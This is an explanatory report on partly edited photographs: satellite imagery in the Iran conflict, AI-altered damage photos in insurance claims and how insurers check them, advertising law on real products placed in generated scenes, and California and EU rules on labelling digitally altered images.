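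European satellites filled part of the gap, but their free pictures are much coarser. The sharpest images from Sentinel-2, part of the European Union's Copernicus programme, have pixels ten metres across. A parked car, at about 4.5 by 1.8 metres, covers less than a tenth of a pixel, so nobody could use these images to match a row of cars. A warehouse of 60 by 30 metres covers 18 pixels, enough to show that something happened to it but not much about what.

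Reporters at *The Washington Post* found 128 satellite images released by Iran and compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 images, according to Kelevitch (2026) in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. They also laid the Iranian images over the latest high-resolution images available from Planet. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were legitimate. The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment, including several radar systems, that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. They identified ten of the structures from older Planet images.

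Iranian media published a forged picture of a destroyed American radar and, within about two months, apparently genuine pictures of damaged ones. A checker who knew only that a picture came from the Iranian side could not have told whether it was genuine.

Access to satellite images could tighten further. The US House intelligence committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial satellite industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, whom the article describes as head of the US office for space commerce, said China could easily supply pictures of the same areas.

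## Edited photographs in insurance and damage claims

Unlike most fact-checkers of war pictures, an insurer that doubts a photograph can send somebody to look at the damaged car. Photo-based claims exist largely to avoid that visit. A driver reports an accident through an app or website and uploads pictures of the damage. A claims handler, often with help from software, estimates the repair cost from the pictures, and the insurer pays the driver or approves a garage. On a small claim, the insurer may do this without anyone on its side seeing the car in person.

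### Four facts behind a payment

Before paying, the insurer needs to know that the object exists, belongs to the claimant and has the damage shown, and that the insured event caused the damage. A photograph of a real car with a legible number plate is strong evidence for the first two. A real room is harder to identify, but its fireplace and windows may match photographs from when the house was last on sale.

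A handler who has just confirmed two of the four facts may well check the other two less carefully, especially if the repair is cheap and the queue is long.

The cause of damage is hard to establish from any photograph. A genuine picture of a dented door doesn't show whether the dent happened in last night's collision or in a car park two years ago. The insurer has to rely on the claimant's account, the other driver and the repair invoice, and often requires only that the picture be consistent with them.

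### What forgers change

In motor claims, the usual edit adds damage to a real vehicle. *The White Lie Effect*, a press release from the insurer Admiral, includes the case of a car with rear damage "added in photoshop". Thomas's BBC Wales report, *Fake damage and imaginary watches*, seems to show the same picture but describes it as AI-generated. Both descriptions could be right, since Photoshop includes AI tools. Thomas also writes that the forger "exaggerated" the damage, so some of it may have been real.

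The van that Allianz traced to a business's own web page is a clearer case. The van was genuine, but the crack in its bumper was AI-generated. Rosanes reports in *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* that the claim was for £1,000 of repairs that never happened. Allianz describes a wider pattern in which criminals take pictures of vehicles from social media, doctor them, and submit them with false invoices as third-party claims, which allege that an insured driver damaged somebody else's property. The genuine van in the photograph helped a stranger pass as its owner, and the real owner may have known nothing about the claim.

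Changing the number plate in a photograph reverses this pattern, because the damage is real but the car's identity is false. Admiral received two claims with pictures of the same badly damaged Land Rover, each with a different plate. Thomas reports that one of the plates was AI-generated and that the forger had also moved it. A handler who examined the crumpled bumper would have found no sign of editing there.

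Invented accident scenes are harder to document. Aviva (2026), another large British insurer, reports that fraudsters use AI to "fabricate accident scenes and damage imagery". Its announcement includes no example, so it is unclear whether these scenes contain the claimants' real cars, as the junction picture does, or are wholly generated. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* includes a wholly generated image of a collision on a suburban English street, but SAS made it as a demonstration.

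| Picture | Genuine part | False part | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rear of a car | The car, and perhaps some of the damage | The added damage | Photoshop or AI; accounts differ |
| Business van | The van | The crack in the bumper | AI |
| Damaged Land Rover | The car and its damage | The number plate | AI |
| Designer watch | Apparently the watch | The damage | AI filter |
| Damaged luggage | The whole photograph, found on the internet | The claim to own the luggage | No editing reported |
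| Gold and diamond watch | None | The whole picture | AI |

One plausible reason replaced settings are rare in this list is that most drivers photograph a dent after they get home, so an insurer doesn't expect to see the junction where the crash happened. An invented junction would also give the insurer more to check than a driveway would, such as the road layout, the weather and the second driver.

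### What the fraud totals count

British insurers have published large fraud figures alongside warnings about AI. These figures cover all detected fraud, including inflated repair bills and exaggerated injuries, not only fraud that involves AI.

Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent motor, home and travel claims in 2025, up 71% from £50.9 million in 2024, and attributes the rise partly to better detection. Aviva's total of £233 million for 2025 isn't comparable with earlier years because it is the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought that July. Zurich detected a record £109.3 million over twelve months (Simms, 2026), and Rosanes gives a twelve-month total for Allianz.

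| Insurer | Period | Detected fraud | Cases | Average per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admiral | 2025 | £86.8 million | not given | not given |
| Allianz | 2025 | nearly £174 million | over 32,400 | about £5,400 |
| Aviva, with Direct Line | 2025 | £233 million | over 18,400 | about £12,700 |
| Zurich | 12 months to November 2026 | £109.3 million | 4,359 | about £25,100 |

The averages differ nearly fivefold, which suggests that the insurers have different customers, count different things, or both. None of these totals has a separate figure for edited photographs.

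The same is true of the industry-wide count. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) first reported £1.16 billion of detected fraudulent claims for 2024, from 98,400 cases. *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026), published in October, gives the ABI's newer figures of £1.34 billion and 93,900 cases for 2025. Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* compares the new total with £1.18 billion for 2024, so the ABI seems to have revised the earlier total. The number of cases must have changed too, because a fall of 2.7% to 93,900 implies about 96,500 cases in 2024.

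The number of detected false claims fell and their average value rose to £14,300, whereas one might expect many more small claims if cheap editing tools were driving the total. In travel insurance, however, cases rose by 85% and averaged only about £1,900 each. AI may have contributed by making it easier to fake a photograph of a broken camera or a receipt, but closer checks by travel insurers could produce the same figures. The totals also cover only detected fraud, so they omit every edit that fooled the insurer.

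Reports of these figures have confused insurance fraud in general with AI fraud. Honest John's headline, *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims*, attributes all of Admiral's rise to edited pictures. The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, does the same with Aviva's total.

A survey by Verisk, an American company that supplies data and software to insurers, found that 99% of insurer respondents had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. This figure includes anyone who had encountered it even once, so it could be high even if the problem were rare. If one claim in a thousand contained a manipulated file, someone who had handled 4,600 claims would have a 99% chance of having received at least one (1 − 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰).

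### Judging damage by eye

The consulting firm Milliman tested how well people recognise fake car damage. Niels van der Laan, a partner there, described the test in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers. Each participant looked at twenty pictures of damage such as flat tyres, hail dents and broken bumpers, and decided which were real. They averaged 46% correct, and neither age nor experience of AI and fraud detection made a significant difference.

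Milliman's report *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025) puts human accuracy at 50%. This figure and the 46% may cover different sets of answers, but the difference hardly matters to an insurer. Van der Laan remarked that 46% is lower than guessing would give, but he didn't say how many people took part. If ten people guessed at random on twenty pictures each, they would quite often average 46% or less, while a hundred people would very rarely do so.

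An overall score also combines two different mistakes: accepting a generated dent, which costs the insurer money, and rejecting a real one, which harms an honest customer. Real handlers also see the policy, the invoice and the claimant's history, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of all fake claims succeed.

Gaweda and colleagues found that metadata, the information stored with a file about its origin, can help expose a fake but is easy to get around. They also found that advanced forensic tools often had trouble detecting fakes. Many online tools require the insurer to upload a customer's photographs to another company, which creates a privacy problem.

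Van der Laan argues for using both people and software because they make different mistakes. His example is a picture of a broken wing mirror in which the reflection shows the mirror still intact. A person can notice the contradiction fairly easily, but a program looking for traces in the pixels may miss it.

Insurers vary widely in how confident they are of detecting fraud. In Verisk's survey, 58% of respondents were very confident of detecting edits to real photos or videos, compared with 32% for deepfakes (Carrier Management, 2026). SAS reports that in its survey with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, no insurance respondent considered their organisation more than moderately prepared for AI fraud. Verisk and SAS both sell fraud-detection software. Neither figure measures how many edits respondents would catch, but Milliman's results suggest that the 58% are too confident.

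### Taking the picture inside the insurer's app

Edits are hard to detect in a finished picture, so an insurer may do better to control how the claimant takes it. In guided capture, the insurer's app opens the phone's camera and prompts the claimant to photograph the number plate, the whole car and the damage. The app sends the pictures straight to the insurer, so the claimant has no chance to edit them first.

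A forger could still display an edited picture on a monitor and photograph the screen. Insurers can make this much harder by asking the claimant to film a video while walking round the car, because the view of a real car changes with the camera's position. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by an American law firm, suggests a live video call in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to pan and zoom. The forger can't prepare a recording because they don't know what the adjuster will ask to see. Software that edits live video convincingly would weaken this defence.

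Guided capture can't help with pictures the driver took at the roadside before opening the app. A signed record from the phone's camera would protect those, but an insurer can't reasonably reject a picture for lacking one.

Debevoise also recommends asking for several photographs from different angles and distances. If a forger edits each one separately, the dent may change shape between them. But as with several generated views of the junction, agreement between the photographs doesn't prove that the dent is real.

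Earlier photographs can show whether damage is new and can expose a reused picture, as they did with Allianz's van. A search by number plate would not link the two Land Rover claims, but a search for similar images across past claims should match the bodywork. These comparisons work only if the insurer has the other picture or can find it.

Van der Laan describes a fraud in which the owner of a badly damaged car edits a picture to make the car look new, takes out comprehensive cover, and later claims for the old damage. He thinks this may be a greater risk in the Dutch market than fake damage. An insurer that uses guided capture only for claims would see genuine damage, compare it with the edited picture on file, and conclude that the damage was recent. Insurers therefore also need to use guided capture when they sell the policy.

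A garage inspection is the strongest check on whether the damage exists, because a mechanic would see that a generated dent isn't on the car. Van der Laan hopes fraud in Dutch motor insurance is still limited because insurers there often send customers to a particular garage. Travel and home insurers are more exposed because they sometimes accept a photograph or receipt as sufficient proof. An insurer also loses this protection if it pays cash against an invoice, because a forger can fabricate the invoice along with the photograph.

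| Check | Does the damage exist? | Did the insured event cause it? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided capture or live video | Good evidence | Little evidence | Accepts real damage from an earlier accident |
| Earlier photographs | Can expose a reused picture | Can show that the damage is recent | The earlier picture may be missing or edited |
| Garage inspection | Best evidence | Some evidence, if the damage doesn't fit the story | Cost, delay and false invoices |
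| Data from the car's own sensors | Indirect evidence | Can indicate how the damage occurred | The insurer needs access to the data |

### What checking costs honest customers

Suppose, for illustration, that inspecting a car costs £100 and always exposes fake damage. Inspection then saves the insurer money if:

share of claims that are false > inspection cost / average claim

For claims of £1,000, like the one for the van, the break-even share is 10%. If only 1% of such claims were false, 100 inspections would cost £10,000 and prevent one payment of £1,000. For claims of £14,300, the ABI's average for detected fraud, the break-even share is 0.7%. Small claims are therefore attractive to forgers, although this calculation ignores that the threat of an inspection may deter some of them.

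A detector can help choose which cars to inspect. In the earlier example, a flag raised the probability of editing from 1% to 14%, which is above the 10% needed to justify an inspection for a £1,000 claim. Most of the flagged customers would still be honest, but an inspection would only delay their payment. In practice, the detector would probably do worse on small dents.

Acting on the flag alone would do far more harm. Admiral warns that people who exaggerate a claim may lose the whole payment and their policy, and may face prosecution. The Insurance Fraud Bureau, a British industry body, says anyone caught goes on the Insurance Fraud Register, which makes it extremely difficult to get insurance in future. An insurer that wrongly labelled an honest customer a fraudster over one photograph could harm that customer for years.

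Customers also edit claim photographs for reasons unrelated to money. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports that, in Verisk's survey, 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust a photo's brightness or contrast, and 41% thought it acceptable to flip or rotate a photo or repair blur. Repairing blur with an AI tool may trigger a detector even if the dent is real. But 15% considered it acceptable to exaggerate damage, so a customer who admits to editing may not be innocent. The most useful follow-up is to ask for the unedited file or inspect the car.

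The hardest cases involve a real loss shown in a falsified photograph. Debevoise gives the example of a lightly damaged car that AI makes look much worse. Many property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, so the insurer might be entitled to refuse to pay even for the real damage. But it would have to prove intent, and a court might find that it had treated the customer unfairly. According to Debevoise, insurers without conclusive proof often pay the undisputed amount and refuse the rest.

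### A cracked table in Manhattan

The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) describes a dispute that year over doubtful photographs. A London academic had rented a flat in Manhattan for two and a half months but left early because she felt unsafe in the area. The host then claimed that she had caused more than £12,000 of damage, and his evidence included pictures of a cracked coffee table.

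Airbnb told the guest that, "after careful review of the photos", she owed £5,314. She appealed, offered a witness who had been with her at checkout, and pointed out that the damage to the table differed between two of the pictures. Two genuine photographs of the same crack should match unless the table was damaged further between them. Five days after the newspaper asked about the case, Airbnb told her it had accepted the appeal. It first offered small sums and eventually refunded the full £4,269 cost of her booking.

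Nobody has established publicly how the host made the pictures. The guest believed he had manipulated them or generated them with AI, while Airbnb told the host only that it could not verify them. *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages*, published by Which?, states as fact that he used AI. If the table was real and the crack was not, this was the same kind of edit as the crack in the van's bumper.

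The guest was in a weaker position than an insurer, which can withhold payment until it has seen the car. She had left New York, and the table was in her accuser's flat. Of the Which? members who said they had been falsely accused of damaging a holiday rental, 40% paid anyway. Which? advises guests to take timestamped photographs or videos of the whole property when they arrive and leave. Guests can edit those too, so it would be safer to send them to the rental company the same day, before either side knows there will be a dispute.

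## Real products in invented scenes under advertising law

A furniture shop photographs one of its sofas against a white wall, then uses an AI editor to place it in an invented sunny living room with a sea view. An insurer that found an invented setting in a claim photo would suspect fraud, but the same edit is usually lawful in an advertisement because few buyers would think the setting is included in the sale.

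The shop might instead keep the white wall but stretch the sofa until a two-seater looks big enough for three. Much less of this picture is false, but it is far more likely to break the law because some customers will buy a sofa that is too small for them.

### What makes an advertisement deceptive

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive advertising. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a picture or claim is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

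- It is likely to mislead consumers, through what the advertisement shows or what it leaves out.
- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the advertiser is aiming at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
- It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

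None of these conditions depends on how the picture was made. The generated living room is normally immaterial, and it might not mislead anyone, since shoppers know shops stage their furniture. The stretched sofa meets all three conditions.

A generated room can mislead buyers about a sofa's size even if the sofa itself is unaltered, because buyers judge size by the objects nearby. Suppose the sofa is 1.6 metres wide and spans 800 pixels. A 2-metre-high door at the same distance from the camera should span 1,000 pixels. If the model draws the door only 800 pixels high, a buyer who assumes the door is a normal height will think the sofa is 2 metres wide, which is 25% too wide. Whether printing the true width corrects that impression depends on what a reasonable buyer would understand from the whole advertisement.

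A setting can imply other claims about a product. A sofa on a rainy terrace looks weatherproof. A lamp that seems to light a whole generated room looks powerful, but the model generated the brightness of the room, so the picture is not evidence of how much light the lamp gives.

### Sandpaper made of plexiglass

The leading American case on faked pictures of this kind concerns three very similar television commercials that Colgate-Palmolive released in 1959 for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1962) described them, a razor seemed to shave sandpaper clean in a single stroke immediately after someone applied the cream. The voice-over said this "proved" the cream's moisturising qualities, but the sandpaper was actually a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it.

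The cream could soften real sandpaper enough to shave it, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking, according to Quimbee's *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, a case summary for law students.

The FTC (1961) ordered the company and its advertising agency to stop. The court of appeals set the order aside because it was so broad that it could have forbidden every undisclosed simulation in a television commercial. The FTC then wrote a narrower order, covering only tests and demonstrations that an advertiser presents as actual proof but that prove nothing because of an undisclosed prop. The court of appeals rejected this order too, and the FTC took the case to the Supreme Court.

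In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the narrower order. The court held that advertisers commit a material deception if they give viewers the false impression of watching a real test that proves a claim. Chief Justice Earl Warren (1965), writing for the court, framed the question so that the truth of the claim about the product didn't matter. Viewers thought they had seen the cream work with their own eyes, which gave them a false reason to buy it.

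The ruling allows some props. Warren discussed the example of a photographer who uses mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights. This is acceptable if the potato only stands in for the ice cream, but deceptive if the advertiser invites viewers to judge the ice cream's texture for themselves from the potato.

The living room behind the sofa is like the potato in the acceptable version, because the shop isn't using it to prove anything. If the shop has an AI editor add red wine spilling from a glass and rolling off the sofa without a stain, it is offering the invented spill as proof that the fabric resists stains. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, that would be deceptive even if real wine would have rolled off too.

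### Marbles in the soup

An advertiser can also mislead people with a real product and no fake scenery. In the late 1960s, the Campbell Soup Company ran advertisements showing bowls of its soup with plenty of solid ingredients at the surface. According to the FTC's 1970 complaint, many of the bowls had clear glass marbles at the bottom. The marbles kept the solids from sinking, so the soup seemed to contain more of them than it did.

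The soup was genuine, and the FTC conceded that the advertisements contained no "affirmative misstatement of fact". It still considered them deceptive because a shopper who saw the bowl would overestimate how much solid food was in the can. Using an AI editor to make a bowl of soup look heartier has the same effect as the marbles.

The resulting order mainly barred Campbell from advertising any food with a test, demonstration or other apparent proof that didn't prove the point, and from misrepresenting the ingredients or contents of its soup. Each violation could cost up to $5,000. The same rules applied to Campbell's advertising agency, unless the agency neither knew nor had reason to know that the evidence or claim was false.

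The Campbell case has less legal weight than the sandpaper case. Campbell and its agency agreed to the order without admitting they had broken the law, so no court ruled on whether the marbles were deceptive. The case is good evidence of what the FTC considers deceptive, but it doesn't bind judges.

The Campbell case also raised an early argument about disclosure. Students Opposing Unfair Practices (SOUP) wanted Campbell's future advertisements to reveal that the FTC had challenged the old ones as deceptive. The commissioners agreed they had the power to require this, but the majority declined, mainly because the FTC had more important cases to spend its resources on. The majority also doubted that an apology years later would do much good. Commissioner Jones dissented, arguing that SOUP deserved a hearing on whether the order protected the public.

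### Recent American decisions about pictures

American regulators have recently paid much attention to what companies say about AI products, which is a separate issue from a seller's use of AI to alter a picture of a sofa. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026), a law firm's monthly update, describes an FTC action over marketing services that were falsely sold as AI-powered. The National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026) reports that the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own forum for settling disputes about advertising claims, has also made AI a priority.

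Two NAD decisions on ordinary product images are more relevant, although neither is about AI. Mondaq's *It's a Dog Eat Dog World* describes a dog food company whose website showed whole fruits and vegetables turning into dried ones. The food contained extracts and nutrients from such plants. NAD found that this was different from containing the whole fruit or vegetable, and that the pictures were misleading.

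The other decision, summarised in *No Substitute for Substance* (Wolin and Desai, 2026), involved before-and-after pictures from the skincare company Pretty Boy. NAD treated the pictures as claims that needed evidence and found the company's evidence insufficient. An advertiser that used AI to smooth the skin in the "after" picture would have even less support for its claim, because the picture would show the effect of the software rather than the product.

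### A robot puppy and an invented bootmaker

In the United Kingdom, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the advertising industry's own code. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the ASA's guidance on AI, the existing rules apply however an advertisement is made. Advertisers also must not use AI-generated depictions of real people to suggest endorsements that those people never gave. If the furniture shop took a genuine photograph of a film star and generated the sofa underneath her, the advertisement would suggest a false endorsement even though her face was authentic.

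In March 2026, the ASA upheld complaints against WiggyDog, which sold a robot toy dog, because the company had no adequate evidence that the toy looked and behaved like a dog. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the advertisement showed lifelike puppies wagging their tails and climbing on a person's legs, while a voice-over said that the toy had "completely fooled" a neighbour who was a vet. The footage appeared to show either real or AI-generated puppies instead of the toy.

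The ASA didn't need to decide whether the puppies were real or generated, because authentic footage of a live puppy would have misled buyers about the toy just as badly. The law firm Wiggin also concludes from the ruling that a notice such as "Ad contains AI-generated content" can't reverse a misleading overall impression. A buyer who read the notice might reasonably think that AI had made the film and still believe that the toy could do what the film showed.

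The Henry's Boots case of April 2025 was about the setting. According to Osborne Clarke (2025), an online shop said that a man named Henry had made leather boots by hand for over 30 years and was now closing his workshop, with up to 80% off. Its website showed pictures of a man making shoes in a workshop, but the ASA understood that AI had generated them and that Henry did not exist. The company never replied to the ASA, which found no evidence that anyone called Henry had made the boots, that the business was closing, or that its "lifetime" guarantee was real.

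Unlike the room around a sofa, the workshop gave people a reason to buy. Customers pay more for handmade boots, and many would feel more comfortable buying them from a craftsman who was retiring.

Both rulings apply to genuine products in false settings only by analogy, because neither company had put an accurate photograph of its product into a generated scene. The WiggyDog footage did not show the product, and the problem with Henry's Boots was an invented maker, along with several false claims in words. The reasoning suggests that the ASA would object to a genuine product in a generated scene only if the scene changed what buyers thought they were getting.

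### Background generators on advertising platforms

Companies that sell advertising space also supply tools for making these scenes. In 2023 Amazon introduced a tool that takes a plain product photograph and generates a setting for it, such as a kitchen counter for a toaster. Google's Product Studio does much the same for shops that list their goods with Google.

In 2024, Google told merchants to keep the metadata that identifies an image as AI-generated. The metadata helps Google and perhaps an investigator, but a shopper looking at the image doesn't see it.

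An advertiser who uses a platform's tool remains responsible for the result. Lewis Silkin cites the ASA's ruling on Stripe & Stare, a clothing company whose advertisement for pyjamas showed a model with her chest exposed. Google's automated tools had produced the advertisement, but the ASA held the company primarily responsible. That case was about offence, but the same principle should apply to a misleading scene, such as one in which the tool draws the door too small beside the sofa. A shop with thousands of products may never look closely at most of its generated rooms, so such errors could easily go unnoticed.

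### California's rule for house photographs

California's Assembly Bill 723, in force since 1 January 2026, goes beyond the general ban on deception by requiring estate agents to disclose digital changes to pictures of homes for sale. Gail Pellerin drafted the bill after her former chief of staff drove an hour to see a house and found that the kitchen in the listing didn't exist. The Real Deal's *New California law bans undisclosed alterations to home listing photos* reports that the real room had a range hood but no cabinets, countertops or appliances.

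The text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 723* (2025) defines a digitally altered image as one that somebody has changed with photo editing software or AI "to add, remove, or change elements in the image". It lists examples:

- inside the home: fixtures, furniture, appliances, flooring, walls, paint colour and floor plans
- outside it: the facade, hardscape (such as paving) and landscape
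- beyond the property: streetlights, utility poles, views through windows and neighbouring properties

The last group was added late. In July 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 723 (Pellerin)* (2025), the bill covered only changes to elements of the property itself, so an agent could probably have erased a utility pole across the street without disclosing it.

An agent need not disclose edits that only adjust lighting, sharpening, white balance, colour, angle, straightening, cropping or exposure, or that make other common adjustments "that do not change the representation of the real property".

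For any other edit, the agent must put a reasonably conspicuous statement on or next to the picture disclosing that it has been altered. The agent must also include in the advertisement a link or QR code to a public web page that clearly identifies the original, and must note in the statement that readers can find the original there. If the agent controls the website where the advertisement appears, the listing must include the original or a link to it.

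The Real Deal reports that the law also applies to photography firms and the listing services that supply property websites. The law's text mentions only agents and people acting on their behalf. It would therefore cover a photographer an agent had hired, but probably not a website that copied the listing for its own purposes.

### A real house with a generated lawn

Suppose an agent photographs a house with bare earth in front and uses an AI editor to replace the earth with a green lawn. The house is the preserved region. Because landscape is on the list, the result is a digitally altered image and the agent must disclose the edit.

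Before the law passed, the California Association of Realtors advised its members to give explicit warnings and offered a sample caption for a picture of a tidied garden: "Here is what the yard could look like with all brush and debris removed." A caption like that under the generated lawn would prevent most misunderstandings, but the law now also requires the agent to supply the photograph of the bare earth.

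The law is less clear if the house has a real lawn that has turned brown and the agent makes it green using only colour correction, which is on the list of exempt edits. The words "that do not change the representation of the real property" may limit every edit on that list or only the "other common photo editing adjustments" at the end. If they limit only those other adjustments, the agent could make the lawn as green as they liked. Reading them as a limit on every edit fits better with the rest of the section, which treats a change of paint colour as an alteration. California's Department of Real Estate was writing regulations under AB 723 in spring 2026, according to the Legislature's analysis of a later bill, and these could settle the point.

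The table compares the California rule with the general test for deception. Its answers are only the most likely ones, because courts have had little time to interpret the law.

| Edit by the agent | Does AB 723 require a notice? | Without a notice, would it mislead buyers about something material? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A brighter exposure | No | Rarely |
| A lawn in place of bare earth | Yes | Probably |
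| A brown lawn turned green by colour correction alone | Depends on the reading | Probably |
| A utility pole removed from the view | Yes | Probably |
| A sofa added to an empty room | Yes | Seldom, if the sofa is the right size for the room |

The law also has a gap, because it covers only images that an agent, or somebody acting for the agent, created or ordered. If a homeowner generated the lawn on a phone and sent the agent the finished picture, the law might not cover it. An agent who knew the lawn was fake could still face discipline under older rules against misrepresentation.

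AB 723 has no penalty of its own. Pellerin said violations would go through the Department of Real Estate's disciplinary process, and a department official said the outcome could range from "a slap on the wrist" to the loss of a licence. But the section it added is part of California's Real Estate Law, and wilfully violating that law is a crime. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2025 (Pellerin)* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as a $10,000 fine, six months in jail, or both, though an agent who forgot a caption is very unlikely to face that.

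### The new law on rental listings

Pellerin followed AB 723 with AB 2025, a bill for rented homes. It became law on 27 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 2025*, 2026). The bill sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

AB 2025 has the same list of elements and exempt corrections as AB 723, but it applies to anyone who advertises a home for rent, including a landlord who has no estate agent's licence, and it also covers wholly generated images. These images need a notice but no original photograph, because none exists. If the landlord started with a photograph of a real flat, the advertisement must include or link to that photograph.

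Renters have particular reasons to want it. According to the Assembly committee, an average of 14 people apply for each listing in Los Angeles County, and people often have to apply for a home without seeing it. Enforcement would be weaker against ordinary landlords. A licensed agent who breaks the rule also breaks the licensing law, but AB 2025 has no separate penalty for an unlicensed landlord. The tenant would have to rely on existing false advertising laws, which the bill leaves in place.

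### Should advertisers disclose every generated setting?

The California laws don't require anyone to show that an edit was material. An agent who adds a sofa to a photo of an empty room must disclose the edit, even if every buyer realises that the sofa isn't included. A similar rule for shops would require a notice whenever a real sofa appeared in a generated room.

One argument for a disclosure rule is that it would be easy to enforce. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, told the Assembly committee that misleading rental pictures are arguably illegal already, but that too many landlords exploit a grey area in the law and a lack of enforcement. To prove deception, somebody has to show how a reasonable buyer would understand a picture and whether the mistake would matter. Under a disclosure rule, it is usually enough to show that somebody changed the picture and left out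 the notice.

Advertisers may also fail to notice everything that an AI editor has changed. The committee quotes DeAnn Wiley, an artist who compared a rental listing in Detroit with the same house on Google Street View. She observed that landlords were using AI to stage their pictures and that the software was "also cleaning up the walls, paint, windows". Such changes are to be expected when an editor redraws the whole picture. A landlord who asks only for furniture may get altered walls too, and a label such as "virtually staged" would then mislead readers, who would assume that only the furniture was fake. Access to the original photograph solves this problem by letting readers see what else changed.

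The California Association of Realtors opposed AB 723 unless the legislature amended it. The association wanted the law to cover only material changes, arguing that buyers already understand that agents present a property in its best light and that trivial edits shouldn't expose anyone to liability. The exemptions in the final law meet part of this objection. The Australian state of New South Wales has considered a narrower rule for rental pictures, which would penalize only undisclosed changes that would "mislead or deceive" a prospective renter. The bill had passed the lower house of the state's parliament by April 2026.

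The objection is stronger for ordinary goods. If the shop built a living room in a studio and photographed the sofa there, the photograph would need no notice, although that room would be no more available to the buyer than a generated one. A rule that treated the two differently would need a justification beyond the use of AI, such as the risk that the software will get the scale wrong or alter the sofa without anyone noticing.

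Too many notices could also do harm. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling some pictures can make people trust the unlabelled ones more. If every generated living room carried a notice, people might put more trust in an unlabelled photo of a sofa that had been stretched by hand in a photo editor.

The case for disclosure is therefore much stronger for homes than for furniture. A house buyer is paying for the lawn and the view, and may travel a long way to see a house that has neither. A sofa buyer gets only the sofa, so mainly needs an accurate picture of it. The shop already has one, because the editor started from a photograph. If shops had to show that photograph next to the generated scene, with the sofa's measurements, buyers could spot a stretched sofa or a door drawn too small, which a notice reading "AI-generated background" would not help them do.

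## Which partial edits the law requires to be labelled

California's AB 723 covers pictures of homes for sale and little else. The European Union, California, China and India also have general laws on AI-generated content, and each has to separate ordinary editing from changes that somebody must disclose. Three edits show where the line falls:

- A teacher photographs herself in her kitchen and has an AI tool blur the room behind her.
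- Somebody takes her photograph, keeps her as she is, and generates a street protest around her.
- Somebody photographs a town hall and has an AI tool add smoke rising from the roof.

All four laws cover the protest and the smoke in some way, but mostly do not cover the blur. They differ more over who has to act and whether ordinary viewers see the result. Here, a *mark* is a signal that software can read, such as a watermark or a signed record, and a *label* is a notice that people can see.

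### The EU's two duties

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the *provider*, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, must mark the system's output as artificially generated or manipulated. The *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses the system, must add a label if the output is a deep fake. A deployer can't rely on the provider's mark, because viewers can't see it without special software.

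Both duties began on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 but kept the substance of the transparency duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to another law firm, COBALT. Deep fakes made before 2 August need no label, so the labelling duty does not cover the forged radar picture that the *Tehran Times* posted in March.

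The Act leaves its key terms fairly open, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Where ordinary editing ends

A provider need not mark an edit if its system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's examples of exempt changes include sharpening, noise reduction, blurring faces, and "deleting and obscuring backgrounds", so the teacher's blurred kitchen needs no mark. A provider must mark a picture if its system inserts, removes or replaces an object or person in a way that changes the meaning, or makes a composite that changes how the picture represents people or events. The protest and the smoke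 must therefore both be marked.

The Commission narrowed the marking requirement during drafting. The earlier draft, as summarised by the law firm Covington, required a mark for removing an object or colourising a black-and-white image. The final version exempts colourisation and requires a mark for object removal only if it changes the image's meaning. Erasing a lamp post from a holiday photograph probably needs no mark now, while erasing a warning sign does. The final rule matches the harm more closely, but software can't apply it reliably without information about the picture's purpose.

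There is also no untouched original to measure an edit against. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a paper on this part of the Act, describes how noise removal can lose some of a photograph's detail and how software often corrects lens distortion automatically. It also demonstrates an editing program removing dust without human intervention. The Commission's guidelines now exempt dust removal by name, but a routine tool can still change what a photograph appears to show. Sharpening is standard editing, yet some viewers saw a weapon in the sharpened frame of Alex Pretti. The exemption shouldn't cover that picture, because its meaning changed, but the person who made it may have given the same instruction as someone sharpening a wedding photograph.

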